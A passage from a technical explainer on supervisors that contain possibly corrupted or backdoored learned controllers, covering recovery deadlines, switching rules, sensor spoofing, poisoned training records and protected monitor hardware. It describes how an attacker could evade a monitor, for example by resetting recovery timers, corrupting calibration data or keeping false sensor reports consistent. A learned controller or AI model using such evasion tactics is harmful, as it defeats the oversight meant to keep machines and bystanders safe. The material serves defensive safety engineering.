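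Shojaei's solution is to let the controller adapt and have the supervisor step in if the controller misses a statistical deadline for recovery. The controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the supervisor still caught cases in which it did not recover.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, the technique that can also set an alarm threshold for a camera network. In general, engineers record *N* recovery times, sort them from shortest to longest, and choose the one at position

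*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

If the next recovery happens under the same conditions as the recorded ones, the probability that it takes longer than the deadline is at most *ε*. With 99 recorded recoveries and *ε* = 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest recorded time. An *ε* of 0.1% would need at least 999 recordings.

Engineers can sometimes calculate a deadline from a model instead. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), an adaptive controller had to bring a simulated plant back into its safe set without knowing some of the plant's parameters. The calculated limit was 2.32 seconds, more than four times the 0.53 seconds the controller took, but calculating it required no sample of past recoveries. The limit applies only to controllers that satisfy the condition used in the calculation, and a corrupted controller might not.

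### What if corruption comes after calibration?

The statistical guarantee does not hold if the controller is compromised in a way that calibration did not capture. Split conformal methods typically assume that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely (*AdaptNC*, 2026). Poisoned weights received after calibration break this assumption, as does a backdoor already present during calibration if its trigger never appeared in those runs.

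Shojaei's results suggest that the error could be large even without an attacker. A retrained version of the controller recovered from only 57% to 67% of faults outside the training range. On the other 33% to 43%, it would miss any recovery deadline, even one set to cover 95% of the faults within the range.

The broken guarantee limited how often the supervisor would interrupt a controller that was going to recover. Without it, the supervisor still takes over from a corrupted controller that never recovers, because that controller still runs past the deadline. The safety risk is what the controller does while the supervisor waits.

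Suppose the plant whose deviation grows by 8% per step has a deviation of 0.2, the learned controller can push by 0.05, and the statistical deadline is 20 steps. If the controller pushes outwards the whole time, the deviation reaches 3.2 by the deadline, well beyond the recoverable radius of 1. The state trigger must therefore stay active as a hard limit during the wait. With a takeover delay of 5 steps, the trigger radius is 0.48. The deviation exceeds this after 4 steps, so the fallback acts in time even though the deadline has not passed.

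With this limit in place, waiting is safe under the usual assumptions of the containment proof, and the deadline only determines how long the supervisor waits inside the trigger set. The limit also makes the method less useful, because the supervisor cannot let an uncorrupted controller leave the trigger set briefly, even when it must do so to recover. The supervisor cannot distinguish this controller from a corrupted one.

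A corrupted controller could also bring the plant back just before each deadline and then disturb it again. A timer that restarts after every recovery would never run out, so the supervisor should also count the attempts or add up the time they take. The calibration data need protection too. With 99 recorded times and a limit of 5%, an attacker who replaces five of those times with very long ones can make the deadline as late as they like.

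Methods that recalibrate while the machine runs help with gradual changes. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes one that becomes more cautious after each wrong prediction, and more so after serious errors. But it adjusts only after an error, and a backdoor may cause harm the first time it is triggered.

### A stricter condition for going back

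A plant that has just returned to the trigger set is still close to its edge, so handing control back immediately may lead to another takeover. In the simulation with unknown parameters, a controller that did not account for its uncertainty brought the plant into the safe set after 0.71 seconds, but the plant then left again, so a supervisor would have been wrong to treat the first crossing as a recovery.

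SOTER therefore uses a smaller re-entry set. Desai and colleagues require three things, stated here in terms of the recoverable set:

- From every recoverable state, the fallback keeps the plant in the recoverable set.
- From every recoverable state, the fallback brings the plant into the re-entry set within a finite time and keeps it there for at least one monitoring period.
- From the re-entry set, no command can take the plant out of the recoverable set within two monitoring periods.

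The monitor takes over as soon as some command could take the plant out of the recoverable set within two periods. It checks two periods ahead because the fallback may not run until one period after the decision. The second requirement is meant to ensure that the learned controller gets control back at all, and the proof of safety does not use it.

These conditions still permit a lot of switching. Desai and colleagues' experiments used the largest re-entry set that the third requirement allows, and its edge is exactly where the takeover happens. Suppose the slow rover uses this rule with ten checks a second. At 2 metres per second, the learned controller loses control just inside 2.84 metres from the wall. After one cycle of braking, the rover is about 2.64 metres away and moving at 1.9 metres per second. At that speed the rule requires only 2.61 metres, so the monitor hands control back.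 If the learned controller is still sending full throttle, it loses control again at the next check.

A stricter rule avoids this, but the fallback must be able to satisfy it. Suppose control returns only when the rover could survive 2 seconds of full throttle, which takes 4 metres from a standstill. If the fallback only brakes, the rover would stop about 0.8 metres from the wall and control would never return. A fallback that drives the rover back to a parking spot at least 4 metres from the wall would satisfy the rule.

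Desai and colleagues left a wide gap between the charge at which the drone's battery supervisor takes over and the charge at which it returns control. The supervisor lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%, so the drone has to recharge before it resumes its patrol.

Desai and colleagues then simulated the whole system for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres of flight. The unverified components were in control more than 96% of the time, and the supervisors prevented 109 potential failures. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash, the monitor had triggered the switch to the fallback, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program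 runs, would prevent these crashes, but they did not test this. A supervisor that returns control can therefore take little working time from the unverified components, but because of the crashes, these runs are not evidence of containment. The obstacles were also fixed and known in advance, and there was no wind.

### Why rapid switching can be unstable

Two controllers that are each stable can make a plant unstable if the supervisor alternates between them. For example, suppose a plant has two deviations, *a* and *b*. The first controller sets the next *a* to 2*b* and the next *b* to zero. The second sets the next *b* to 2*a* and the next *a* to zero. Either controller alone removes both deviations within two steps.

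If *a* starts at 0, *b* starts at 1, and the controllers switch at every step, the first controller makes *a* equal to 2, the second makes *b* equal to 4, the first makes *a* equal to 8, and the deviation keeps doubling. Each controller lets the deviation grow for one step before shrinking it, and the switch comes before it can shrink the deviation. If each controller stays in charge for two steps, both deviations disappear.

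A minimum dwell time prevents this kind of growth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use one for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement. Their supervisor returns control to the learned controller only if two conditions hold:

- The state predicted for the next step, under the learned controller's command, is inside the region from which the fallback can keep the robot stable and safe.
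- At least the dwell time *T*_d has passed since the takeover.

Both conditions are necessary, because the robot may not have recovered when the dwell time ends. If a slope slows the recovery, for example, the robot may still be near the edge. Jäger and colleagues also mention a more flexible rule based on the average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

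The rule imposes a dwell time only before control returns to the learned controller. Also requiring the learned controller to stay in charge for a minimum period would undermine containment, because the monitor might have to take over during that period.

With a correct monitor, the doubling in the example could not take the plant out of the recoverable set, because the fallback would take over before the plant reached the edge. Rapid switching can still make a machine jerk back and forth and wear out its brakes. It can also invalidate the proof if the fallback has a memory, such as the running total in a PID controller, and the designers checked the fallback only with that total at zero. The supervisor can avoid this by resetting the total to zero at each takeover.

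### Dwell times for an unknown plant

Calculating a dwell time usually requires a model of the plant, and damage can make the model wrong. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) studies a plant with several operating modes whose dynamics are unknown. Something outside the algorithm chooses the next mode, and the algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the plant until then.

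The dwell time has to be long enough to satisfy, from each switch to the next,

expected |*x*|² at the next switch ≤ *α* × expected |*x*|² at this switch + *β* × noise variance

where |*x*| is the size of the deviation, *α* is a number below 1 that the designer chooses, and *β* depends on the controllers and their cost functions. If the deviation can at first grow by a factor of up to *κ* but shrinks by a fraction *γ* per step, then without noise its size after *τ* steps is at most *κ*(1 − *γ*)^*τ* times what it was. With *κ* = 4, *γ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.5, the dwell time has to be 17 steps. If the true *γ* is only 0.05, it has to be 34, so a modest error in the model can make a dwell time much too short.

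The algorithm estimates the dynamics from the plant's recorded states and keeps a range of models that fit the data. It uses this range to choose both the controller and the dwell time. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues compare its total cost with that of a method that knows the dynamics from the start. The extra cost grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, ignoring logarithmic factors and "malignant" switches, which tend to raise the cost of later switches. The extra cost per switch therefore falls slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many switches.

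This result could help a supervisor decide how long a fallback should stay in charge after damage to the machine. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust the learned controller again. The result assumes that the algorithm can apply a stabilising controller in every mode, which rules out a corrupted controller, and it limits only the expected size of the deviation, which is not enough for containment.

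### If the returned controller is still corrupted

A learned controller that does nothing while the fallback is in charge is unchanged when it regains control. Suppose the plant drifts by 8% per step, the takeover delay is 5 steps, and the fallback can push by 0.1. If the supervisor returns control only when the plant is exactly on target, a corrupted controller that always pushes outwards runs the plant for 12 steps at a time, and the fallback needs 19 to bring it back. If the supervisor returns control as soon as the deviation is below the trigger radius of 0.48, the controller runs for 5 steps at a time and the fallback for 11 to 15. The stricter rule cuts the number of takeovers by about two fifths, but under both rules the plant is contained and the machine does no useful work.

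Some designs avoid the repetition by locking the controller out. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the supervisor stores an escape plan, much as Black-Box Simplex does. When it finds a fault in the main controller, it follows this plan and then switches permanently to the fallback. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a temporary lockout, which keeps the fallback in charge until a specified condition is met. This can, for example, give a human operator time to investigate.

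The AutoSafe tests suggest how much performance permanent lockout loses, because a margin of 1 leaves the fallback in charge throughout. With that margin, the cart-pole scored 304 instead of 478. The quadrotor scored 10, compared with 741 at the best setting without violations, so its fallback kept it safe but hardly did the task. Permanent lockout also lets an attacker disable a healthy controller by forcing a single takeover.

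A supervisor can't always guarantee that it will return control within a fixed number of steps. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, tried to build shields for drone mission planning that would do so whatever the supervised system did, but no such shield existed for their drones. Their alternative cooperates with the system to recover as soon as possible, and can handle further failures during the recovery. If a corrupted controller doesn't cooperate, the correction may never end, which is acceptable for containment but locks the controller out.

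A sensible compromise is to return control after an isolated takeover but lock the controller out after several close together. The SOTER simulation had about one successful takeover an hour. If takeovers happened independently at that rate, the chance of three within any one minute would be less than 2% over the whole 104 hours. A controller that keeps driving at a wall would cause three within seconds. Real takeovers tend to cluster, for example in a narrow passage, so engineers would have to set the limit from the machine's own records. A corrupted controller could space out its misbehaviour to stay under the limit, but the machine could still work between takeovers.

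### Can retraining repair the controller?

After a takeover, the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the neural controller, penalising commands that would have made the plant unrecoverable, and later returns control to it. The SeC-Learning Machine is a related Simplex design for controllers that continue to learn on the real plant. Its verified fallback controller keeps the plant safe and also teaches the learner to correct its unsafe behaviour.

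Both designs can help a controller that has learned the right task imperfectly, for instance because its simulator differed from the real machine. A false reward is harder to overcome, because retraining with it reinforces the wrong task. In the earlier reward-poisoning example, the false reward per cycle was 0.4 for full throttle near a wall and 0.1 for full braking. If the rover drives at the wall for 26 cycles before the supervisor takes over, it earns 7.8 more than it would by braking. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, driving at the wall therefore still earns more than braking if the takeover penalty is below 7.8.

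A larger penalty can stop the rover from causing takeovers, but it does not restore the original task. The rover may learn to drive at full throttle wherever the supervisor allows it. The cart-pole tests show a harmless version of this. The learner and the fallback had different target positions, and AutoSafe raised *p*, which reduced the fallback's influence inside the boundary. It would presumably do the same if an attacker had chosen the learner's target.

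The penalty must also reach the learner by a route the attacker cannot alter. If it is sent with the corrupted reward, the attacker can add the same amount back. The supervisor could instead clip the task reward to a fixed range and then subtract the penalty, so that the attacker could not cancel it.

Retraining can repair the controller's performance on the task only if engineers first restore a true reward, for example by computing it from a separate sensor. They also have to discard the experience stored during the attack, because many learning programs reuse old records and would continue to train on the false rewards in them. Even then, a backdoor may remain, because if its trigger doesn't appear during retraining, the controller never makes the harmful response and so is never penalized for it.

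## What if the supervisor's own measurements or model are corrupted?

A supervisor gives less protection if it depends on the same sensors or training records as the learned controller, because one false reading or poisoned record can then cause both to fail.

The slow rover's distance sensor reads a metre too long, an error that hid the penalty for approaching walls during training. If the monitor uses the same sensor and the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, the monitor takes over at a reading of 2.41 metres. The wall is then only 1.41 metres away, and the rover hits it at about 1.1 metres per second despite full braking.

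In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied this kind of failure in simulated cars. The cars' automatic emergency braking relied on a list of objects that other software compiled from laser scans. With correct lists, the cars had no collisions in highway traffic. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the braking system treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

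False obstacles caused the opposite failure, with needless emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Requiring three detections in a row before emergency braking cut the needless braking by 63.7%, and slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the collisions to 9.4%. But waiting for three detections also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten detections a second, it adds 0.2 seconds, and the fast rover had only 0.30 seconds in total.

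### When do the measurements still reveal the state?

A channel is one stream of measurements, such as the readings of one sensor. A plant is observable through a set of channels if their readings over several steps, together with the known commands, fit only one state. The rover is observable through a distance sensor, because two successive distances also determine its speed, but not through a speed sensor, because the same speeds could occur at any distance from the wall.

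In the linear model x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the measurements at step k are y(k) = Cx(k), where each row of C describes one channel. If the state has n variables, the plant is observable if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Different states then always produce different readings.

A plant is k-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any k sensors. A rover with three distance sensors and one speed sensor is 2-sparse observable, because at least one distance sensor always remains. A rover with two distance sensors and ten speed sensors is only 1-sparse observable, because losing both distance sensors leaves its position unknown.

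In October 2026, Al-Eryani proved a limit on supervisors facing an attacker who can write anything on a fixed set of up to *q* channels and can also influence the learned controller. With no measurement noise or takeover delay, a monitor that takes over only once the plant has left the trigger set can guarantee safety if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

To tolerate up to *q* false channels, the monitor must be able to determine the state after any 2*q* channels are removed, because it can't tell which ones are false. Suppose two states each fit all but at most *q* channels. Then at most 2*q* channels fail to fit one or both states, and the rest fit both. If the rest are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

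That argument fails with only two distance sensors. If one reads 3 metres and the other reads 1.5 while the rover moves at 2 metres per second, one of them must be wrong, but no amount of computation can determine which. If the wall is 3 metres away, the monitor has to leave the learned controller in charge, but if it is 1.5 metres away, the rover can no longer stop in time.

The "only if" half of the theorem relies on a reachability assumption, which is that the learned controller can, within its command limits, drive the plant out of the safe set in a direction the monitor cannot detect. Without this assumption, a plant may fail the observability condition and still be safe. In Al-Eryani's example network, the assumption failed when the controller had one or two actuators and held when it had three or more.

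### Measuring only what safety depends on

The monitor often needs less than the full state. If the rover is driving towards a long, straight wall, its position along the wall doesn't affect whether it will hit it. Three sensors that measure distance to the wall therefore protect the rover against one corrupted sensor, even if only one sensor measures its position along the wall.

Al-Eryani writes the quantities that matter for safety as an output, *Hx*. The theorem still holds if full observability is replaced with a weaker condition. Under this condition, whichever 2*q* channels are removed, any two states that the monitor cannot tell apart must have the same *Hx*.

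The example is again Al-Eryani's simulated mobile phone network, with six cells in a ring. Each state variable is the difference between one cell's load and its target, and a difference of 1 means overload. Six channels come from phones' reports and two from counters inside the base stations. The number of false channels that the network can tolerate depends on how its operator defines safety:

| Loads that the safety condition covers | False channels tolerated |
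|---|---|
| Every cell separately | 1 |
| One cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Three neighbouring or three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load of the network | 3 |

The gain also depends on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, a condition on the total load produced a gain in 78% of cases, but never in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain. A narrower condition also protects less. For example, a monitor that checks only the total can miss an overloaded cell if another cell has spare capacity. Designers should therefore leave out only quantities that cannot cause harm.

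Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, had already found a similar condition for a safety filter. They also showed that if a plant stays observable after losing any *q* channels, but can become unobservable after losing 2*q*, only finitely many states are possible. A supervisor could then plan for all of them.

### Covering every possible state

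A monitor can work out every state consistent with the measurements and take over as soon as any of them lies outside the trigger set. In the example with two distance sensors, it would take over because the wall might be 1.5 metres away. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since such a monitor may take over while the plant is still inside the trigger set.

Al-Eryani compared this monitor with three others in the cellular network, using a model in which deviations grow by up to 48% per step. The attacker controlled two channels, one more than the network can tolerate.

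| How the monitor decides | Takeover | Largest deviation (safe limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one consistent estimate, which the attacker can influence | never | 52.9 |
| Trusts the estimate that best fits all channels | step 14 | 0.77 |
| Takes over when the consistent states disagree | step 5 | 0.23 |
| Takes over when any consistent state is outside the trigger set | step 13 | 0.58 |

With the first monitor, the network left the safe set at step 16. By then the true deviation was about 65 times the estimate, which had been falling steadily. The last monitor stayed safe and let the learned controller work eight steps longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement. The last monitor took over too late, at step 18, when it did not correct for the age of its measurements.

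The second monitor, which uses an ordinary least-squares estimate, survived this attack, but one successful run does not show that it would survive other attacks. The attacker also knew the network's model exactly. In a separate calculation, an attacker whose model was wrong by 1% left traces above the assumed noise level in 92% of random trials.

These results come from a linear simulation in a single-author preprint whose code was not yet public. They are better evidence for the reasoning about monitors than for how a real network would behave.

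Noise makes the set of consistent states larger. Suppose *v̄* limits the total noise over the measurement window, *τ* is the trigger radius, and the learned controller should be able to work without interruption inside a smaller radius *τ*₀. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor causes no needless takeovers inside *τ*₀ if and only if

*γ* ≥ 2*v̄*/(*τ* − *τ*₀)

The margin *γ* measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant output shows up in the channels that remain after the worst-case loss of 2*q* channels. In one example, *γ* is 0.913, *τ* is 0.30 and *τ*₀ is 0.20, so the network can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. With more noise, the monitor still takes over in time, but it also interrupts a healthy controller.

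That safety result holds without an observability condition, but only if the assumed upper limits on the noise and on the number of false channels are correct. If the attacker controls more channels than the designers assumed, the true state may be missing from the set. If the noise has no upper limit, the same thing can happen by chance.

### Can the fallback work without knowing the state?

The fallback may need measurements as well. Full braking stops the rover whatever its sensors read, but the gentler fallback, which parks it 1 metre from the wall, calculates its command from distance and speed. A distance reading that is 1 metre too long would send the rover up to the wall.

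Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, therefore choose commands that are safe for every possible state. Their filter trusts no sensor in advance. If up to *s* of the *p* sensors may be false, it works as follows:

1. For every group of *p* − *s* sensors, it finds the state that best explains their recent readings.
2. It discards a group if the remaining error is larger than noise could cause.
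3. It carries each remaining state forward to the present and adds a margin for noise.
4. It looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the safety condition for all these states.

The drone's filter used two position sensors and two speed sensors for each horizontal axis. Losing both position sensors on one axis would leave that position unknown, so false readings from a single sensor can leave several possible states. In flight tests on a real drone, the filter prevented unsafe behaviour that occurred during a sensor attack when the filter was not used.

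The proof assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is difficult to check beforehand. If one possible state is close to the eastern edge of the permitted area and moving east, and another is close to the western edge and moving west, there may be no command that is safe for both. In such cases the drone's software commanded zero velocity, which is cautious, but the proof does not cover it. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the idea of checking all possible states to nonlinear plants.

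Computing time limits these methods. If one of eight sensors is false, there are only 8 groups to check, but if five of 30 are false, there are 142,506. Al-Eryani's monitor also searches combinations and, according to the paper, would be too slow for the network's control cycle. Engineers can at least check the observability condition efficiently before the machine starts. For a simulated network of 500 cells, a faster method took about three minutes.

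### When an attacker forces the takeover

A monitor that covers every possible state protects the plant but gives an attacker some control over when the supervisor takes over. Below the 2*q* threshold, an attacker can force a takeover at any time by pushing the plant as far as the trigger radius in a hidden direction. Better computation cannot prevent this, because the measurements lack the information the monitor would need.

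Needless takeovers can be dangerous when other people or vehicles are close by. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the runs with needless braking, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision. If the safe set covers only the car's distance from obstacles ahead, the containment proof does not rule out a collision with the vehicle behind.

Forced takeovers can also trigger the lockout of a healthy controller. Designers could have the supervisor record which channels disagreed before each takeover, so an operator can inspect those sensors before deciding whether the controller is faulty.

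An attacker can also create a real danger instead of reporting a false one. Al-Eryani simulated devices that placed extra load on one cell. The monitor measured the true load and took over correctly, and the network stayed safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period. With 5, the fallback could not remove the load fast enough, and more sensors would not have helped.

### Sensors the attacker cannot reach

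The 2*q* condition allows for corruption in any channel. Designers often know that an attacker can reach some sensors but not others. If the trusted sensors alone provide all the information needed for safety, the monitor can ignore the rest, however many of them are corrupted. One trusted distance sensor would be enough for the rover if its noise were low enough for the monitor to calculate speed from successive readings.

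With two trusted counters, the six-cell network tolerated only one false channel, whether the attacker could reach any channel or only the phones' reports. Adding a third trusted counter let it tolerate two false channels in the first case and false readings in all six phone reports in the second.

The positions of trusted sensors can matter as much as their number. Placing two counters in neighbouring cells raised the tolerance to two false channels, but placing them on opposite sides of the ring left it at one. Another layout could give the opposite result, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for their own plant.

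Encrypting or digitally signing a sensor's messages doesn't by itself make the sensor trusted. A valid signature shows that a message came from the right device and arrived unaltered. As Al-Eryani points out, a phone can accurately report a bad connection that its owner has deliberately caused.

Agreement between devices is also weak evidence if they all rely on measurements that an attacker can influence. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that gave each of five software agents a trust score based on how well its report matched the others' predictions. When a single agent was wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. Under an attack that kept all the reports consistent, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left the safe set at step 16. Such a monitor needs at least one source of information that the attacker cannot influence.

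Some sensors are partly trustworthy because an attacker can shift their readings only by a limited amount. Designers can treat the largest possible shift as additional noise. The example network could tolerate a shift of up to about 0.13 on every phone-derived channel.

### Design the fallback from protected data

Even with uncorrupted measurements, a monitor can reach the wrong conclusion if its model of the plant is wrong. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network. The fitted matrix A was off by only 0.14%, but the rank test then gave three as the number of false channels the network could tolerate, when the true number was one. The error made hidden states look observable, although the difference would have been far too faint to detect in practice. Counting a state as observable only when its margin exceeded 0.001 restored the correct answer.

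Poisoned records can cause much larger errors. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, June 2026) is about designing a controller from recorded commands and measurements when engineers don't know the plant's model. The commands and some of the measurements are in protected storage, but an attacker may have changed the remaining measurements in any way.

They prove that adding the unprotected measurements to the protected ones cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, whatever measure of performance the engineers choose. An attacker could have written anything in the unprotected measurements, so any plant that fits the protected measurements also fits the full set under some possible alteration. The unprotected measurements therefore cannot rule out any plant that the protected ones allow.

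The proof is for linear plants without noise, but it covers any controller designed from such records, including a fallback. Suppose protected brake tests show that the slow rover can brake at somewhere between 0.8 and 1 metre per second squared, and the estimate from an unprotected driving log is exactly 1. The fallback may need 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the log does not justify reducing that allowance to 2 metres. If the estimate from the log is instead 0.5, the engineers should repeat the brake tests. A supervisor that adopted the lower figure automatically would allow 4 metres for braking, so anyone who could edit the log could make it take over early.

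Checking the records more carefully doesn't remove the limit. Shinohara and colleagues also prove that no test of the dataset alone can determine whether it is clean, because a poisoned record of one plant can be identical to a clean record of another. Adding unprotected channels doesn't help, even if the attacker has changed only one. A monitor can compare sensors when engineers already know what each one measures, but here they are still using the records to find that out. Outside knowledge, such as a long stretch of data that nobody could have altered, can help.

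A third result is that if the records of a measured quantity are unprotected, no controller designed only from those records can be guaranteed to keep that quantity within a fixed range. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protected storage for every measurement that appears in a hard safety limit. For the rover, those measurements are distance and speed.

Secure DeePC, a method for recovering from poisoned data, starts with a predictive controller that uses only the protected records and adds small random changes to its commands. Once the commands have varied enough, the software learns how the missing measurements depend on the protected ones. It then reconstructs the altered records and resumes control with the full dataset.

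The ordinary method became unstable in all 20 simulated trials on a cart with an inverted pendulum, where the attacker had altered the recorded speeds. A controller that used only protected data followed its target but broke the speed limit. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at first and obeyed it after the reconstruction.

That initial violation makes the method unsuitable as a fallback that must guarantee containment from its first command. Engineers could run the reconstruction in a safe test area, but they would still need uncorrupted sensors there. The method assumes that all measurements during operation are correct and noise-free, so it does not cover an attack on both the records and the sensors.

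### Keeping the supervisor's software out of reach

An attacker who gains control of the main software could bypass the monitor or change the numbers it uses. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other programs on the same chip cannot read or alter, can prevent this without a second computer. A hypervisor, which runs several operating systems separately on one machine, can also isolate the monitor from the main software.

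*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses the protected part to store the controller's inputs and settings, check its output, and respond when a check fails. The main controller stays outside because moving it inside would make the protected software harder to verify, and every update to the controller would give attackers another way in.

Their example is an antilock braking system, which keeps a car's wheels from slipping too much. The software checks whether the slip stays between two limits that close in on its target over time:

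limits = target ± e^(−*ωξt*)

Here *t* is time in seconds, and *ω* and *ξ* describe how quickly and smoothly the system should respond. If the slip crosses a limit, or the controller misses its deadline, an unmodified backup controller takes over.

In simulation, a car braking from 35 to 5 metres per second normally needed 62.87 metres. The attacks changed the target slip, which is normally 0.12.

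| Target set by the attacker | Detection time | Extra braking distance without CyFence | Extra braking distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 0.76 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 8.99 m | 1.32 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 27.81 m | 0.99 m |

The smallest change took longest to detect but did the least harm. Longari and colleagues measured the added computing time on a real processor board. It was 502 microseconds per cycle, or 27 if the software looked up the limits in a stored table. The braking system has 5 milliseconds per cycle, so even the slower version uses about a tenth of it.

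CyFence checks whether the braking system responds as designed, not whether the car can still stop before an obstacle. Designers who want containment would instead have to put a monitor based on the recoverable set, along with its fallback, in the protected part.

The protected part also needs correct inputs. Longari and colleagues assume that readings arriving over the car's network are true. The processor can give only the protected part access to a directly connected sensor, so that compromised software on the same chip cannot alter its readings. But if a reading is already false when it arrives over the network, the protected software will store it securely and still use it in the check.

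## How have takeovers worked on real machines?

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, has taken over from a human pilot in flight. The other tests in this section used a supervisor to oversee learned controllers in laboratories, on a test track or in simulation. In most of them, nobody had poisoned the controller, and the researchers created the danger, for example by pushing the machine or altering its commands.

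### A fighter with an unconscious pilot

Engineers installed Auto GCAS on the jets in the autumn of 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

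The controller here was human, and the fault was his loss of consciousness. The trigger was a predicted collision, and the fallback was a fixed manoeuvre. The account doesn't give the takeover delay, but the altitudes it reports can be used to estimate how much time there was. The aircraft was falling at an average of at least 900 feet per second, so all three radio calls came within about four seconds. At that rate, a takeover more than about three seconds later would have been too late.

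Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so if such a system took over early, it would interrupt manoeuvres that the pilot could finish safely. Waiting also gives a conscious pilot time to respond to the warnings. The latest safe moment to take over depends on how much height the aircraft needs to roll level and pull up, just as a rover's depends on its stopping distance.

One rescue cannot show how often the system would act needlessly or too late. An unconscious pilot is also an easier case than a corrupted controller, which might keep pushing the nose down until the system takes over.

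### A neural network with no access to the motors

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used neural networks to control a pendulum and a rover. In both machines, a hypervisor makes one chip work as two separate computers. One runs Linux and the neural network, and the other runs the monitor and the fallback. Only the second can access the motors and the sensors that the monitor uses. The network receives measurements and sends back commands as messages, so an intruder in Linux has no other way to reach the motors. Three members of the team have a stake in the company that makes the hypervisor.

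The pendulum is a rod that swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm, and a motor turns the arm to keep the rod upright. The team trained a small network for this task in simulation, without poisoning it. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes xᵀPx, the same kind of number as for the parking rover. If this number reaches 1, a simple linear controller takes over, and the network gets control back once the number is below 0.1. The linear controller also takes over if the network's commands stop arriving on time.

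In the test shown in the paper, the network responded badly to a push and drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and handed control back to the network. The team calls its experiments extensive but doesn't say how many it ran, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

No proof covers these takeovers, because the monitor checks only the present state and does not allow for what the network could do before the next check. The team left out this look-ahead to save computing time, arguing that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. To check the ellipsoid, they simulated the fallback from points along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered every time, but they acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

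The longest time in their measurements, 3.98 milliseconds, is how long the state takes to reach the network and the network's command takes to return. It measures the delay of the controller being replaced, not the takeover delay. Computing xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond. Most of the takeover delay probably comes from waiting for the next check and the next motor command, which the computer sends every 4 milliseconds, and from the motor's response. The team did not time the full takeover.

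The rover drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. Its network had learned to do this by reinforcement learning in simulation, again without poisoning. The monitor uses distances from a laser scanner. As the rover approaches a wall or an obstacle, the fallback first limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person lets it continue. The team ran three tests of this arrangement:

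- They made the controller drive straight at a wall at close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second. The rover slowed down in stages and stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. The supervisor ordered a stop within one scanner cycle of 100 milliseconds.
- They imitated an attack by doubling every command from the network, so that it could ask for 2 metres per second instead of 1. The supervisor limited the speed several times, and the rover finished the course without a full stop.

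Driving at the wall comes closest to the worst command assumed in a containment proof. When the team doubled the network's commands, those commands were still meant to follow the corridor, and the team concedes that doubling them may not count as a proper cyberattack. The 100 milliseconds covers only the order to stop. At top speed, the rover would travel another 30 centimetres in that time before braking.

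The supervisor gave less protection at the sides. The corridor was about two metres wide, so the team kept the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. The team assumed that the network would never command more than 1 metre per second, but that assumption fails if an attacker can double its commands. The rover got through the test, but it might have hit the side wall if the controller had deliberately steered into it at top speed.

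### A small racing car on a narrow track

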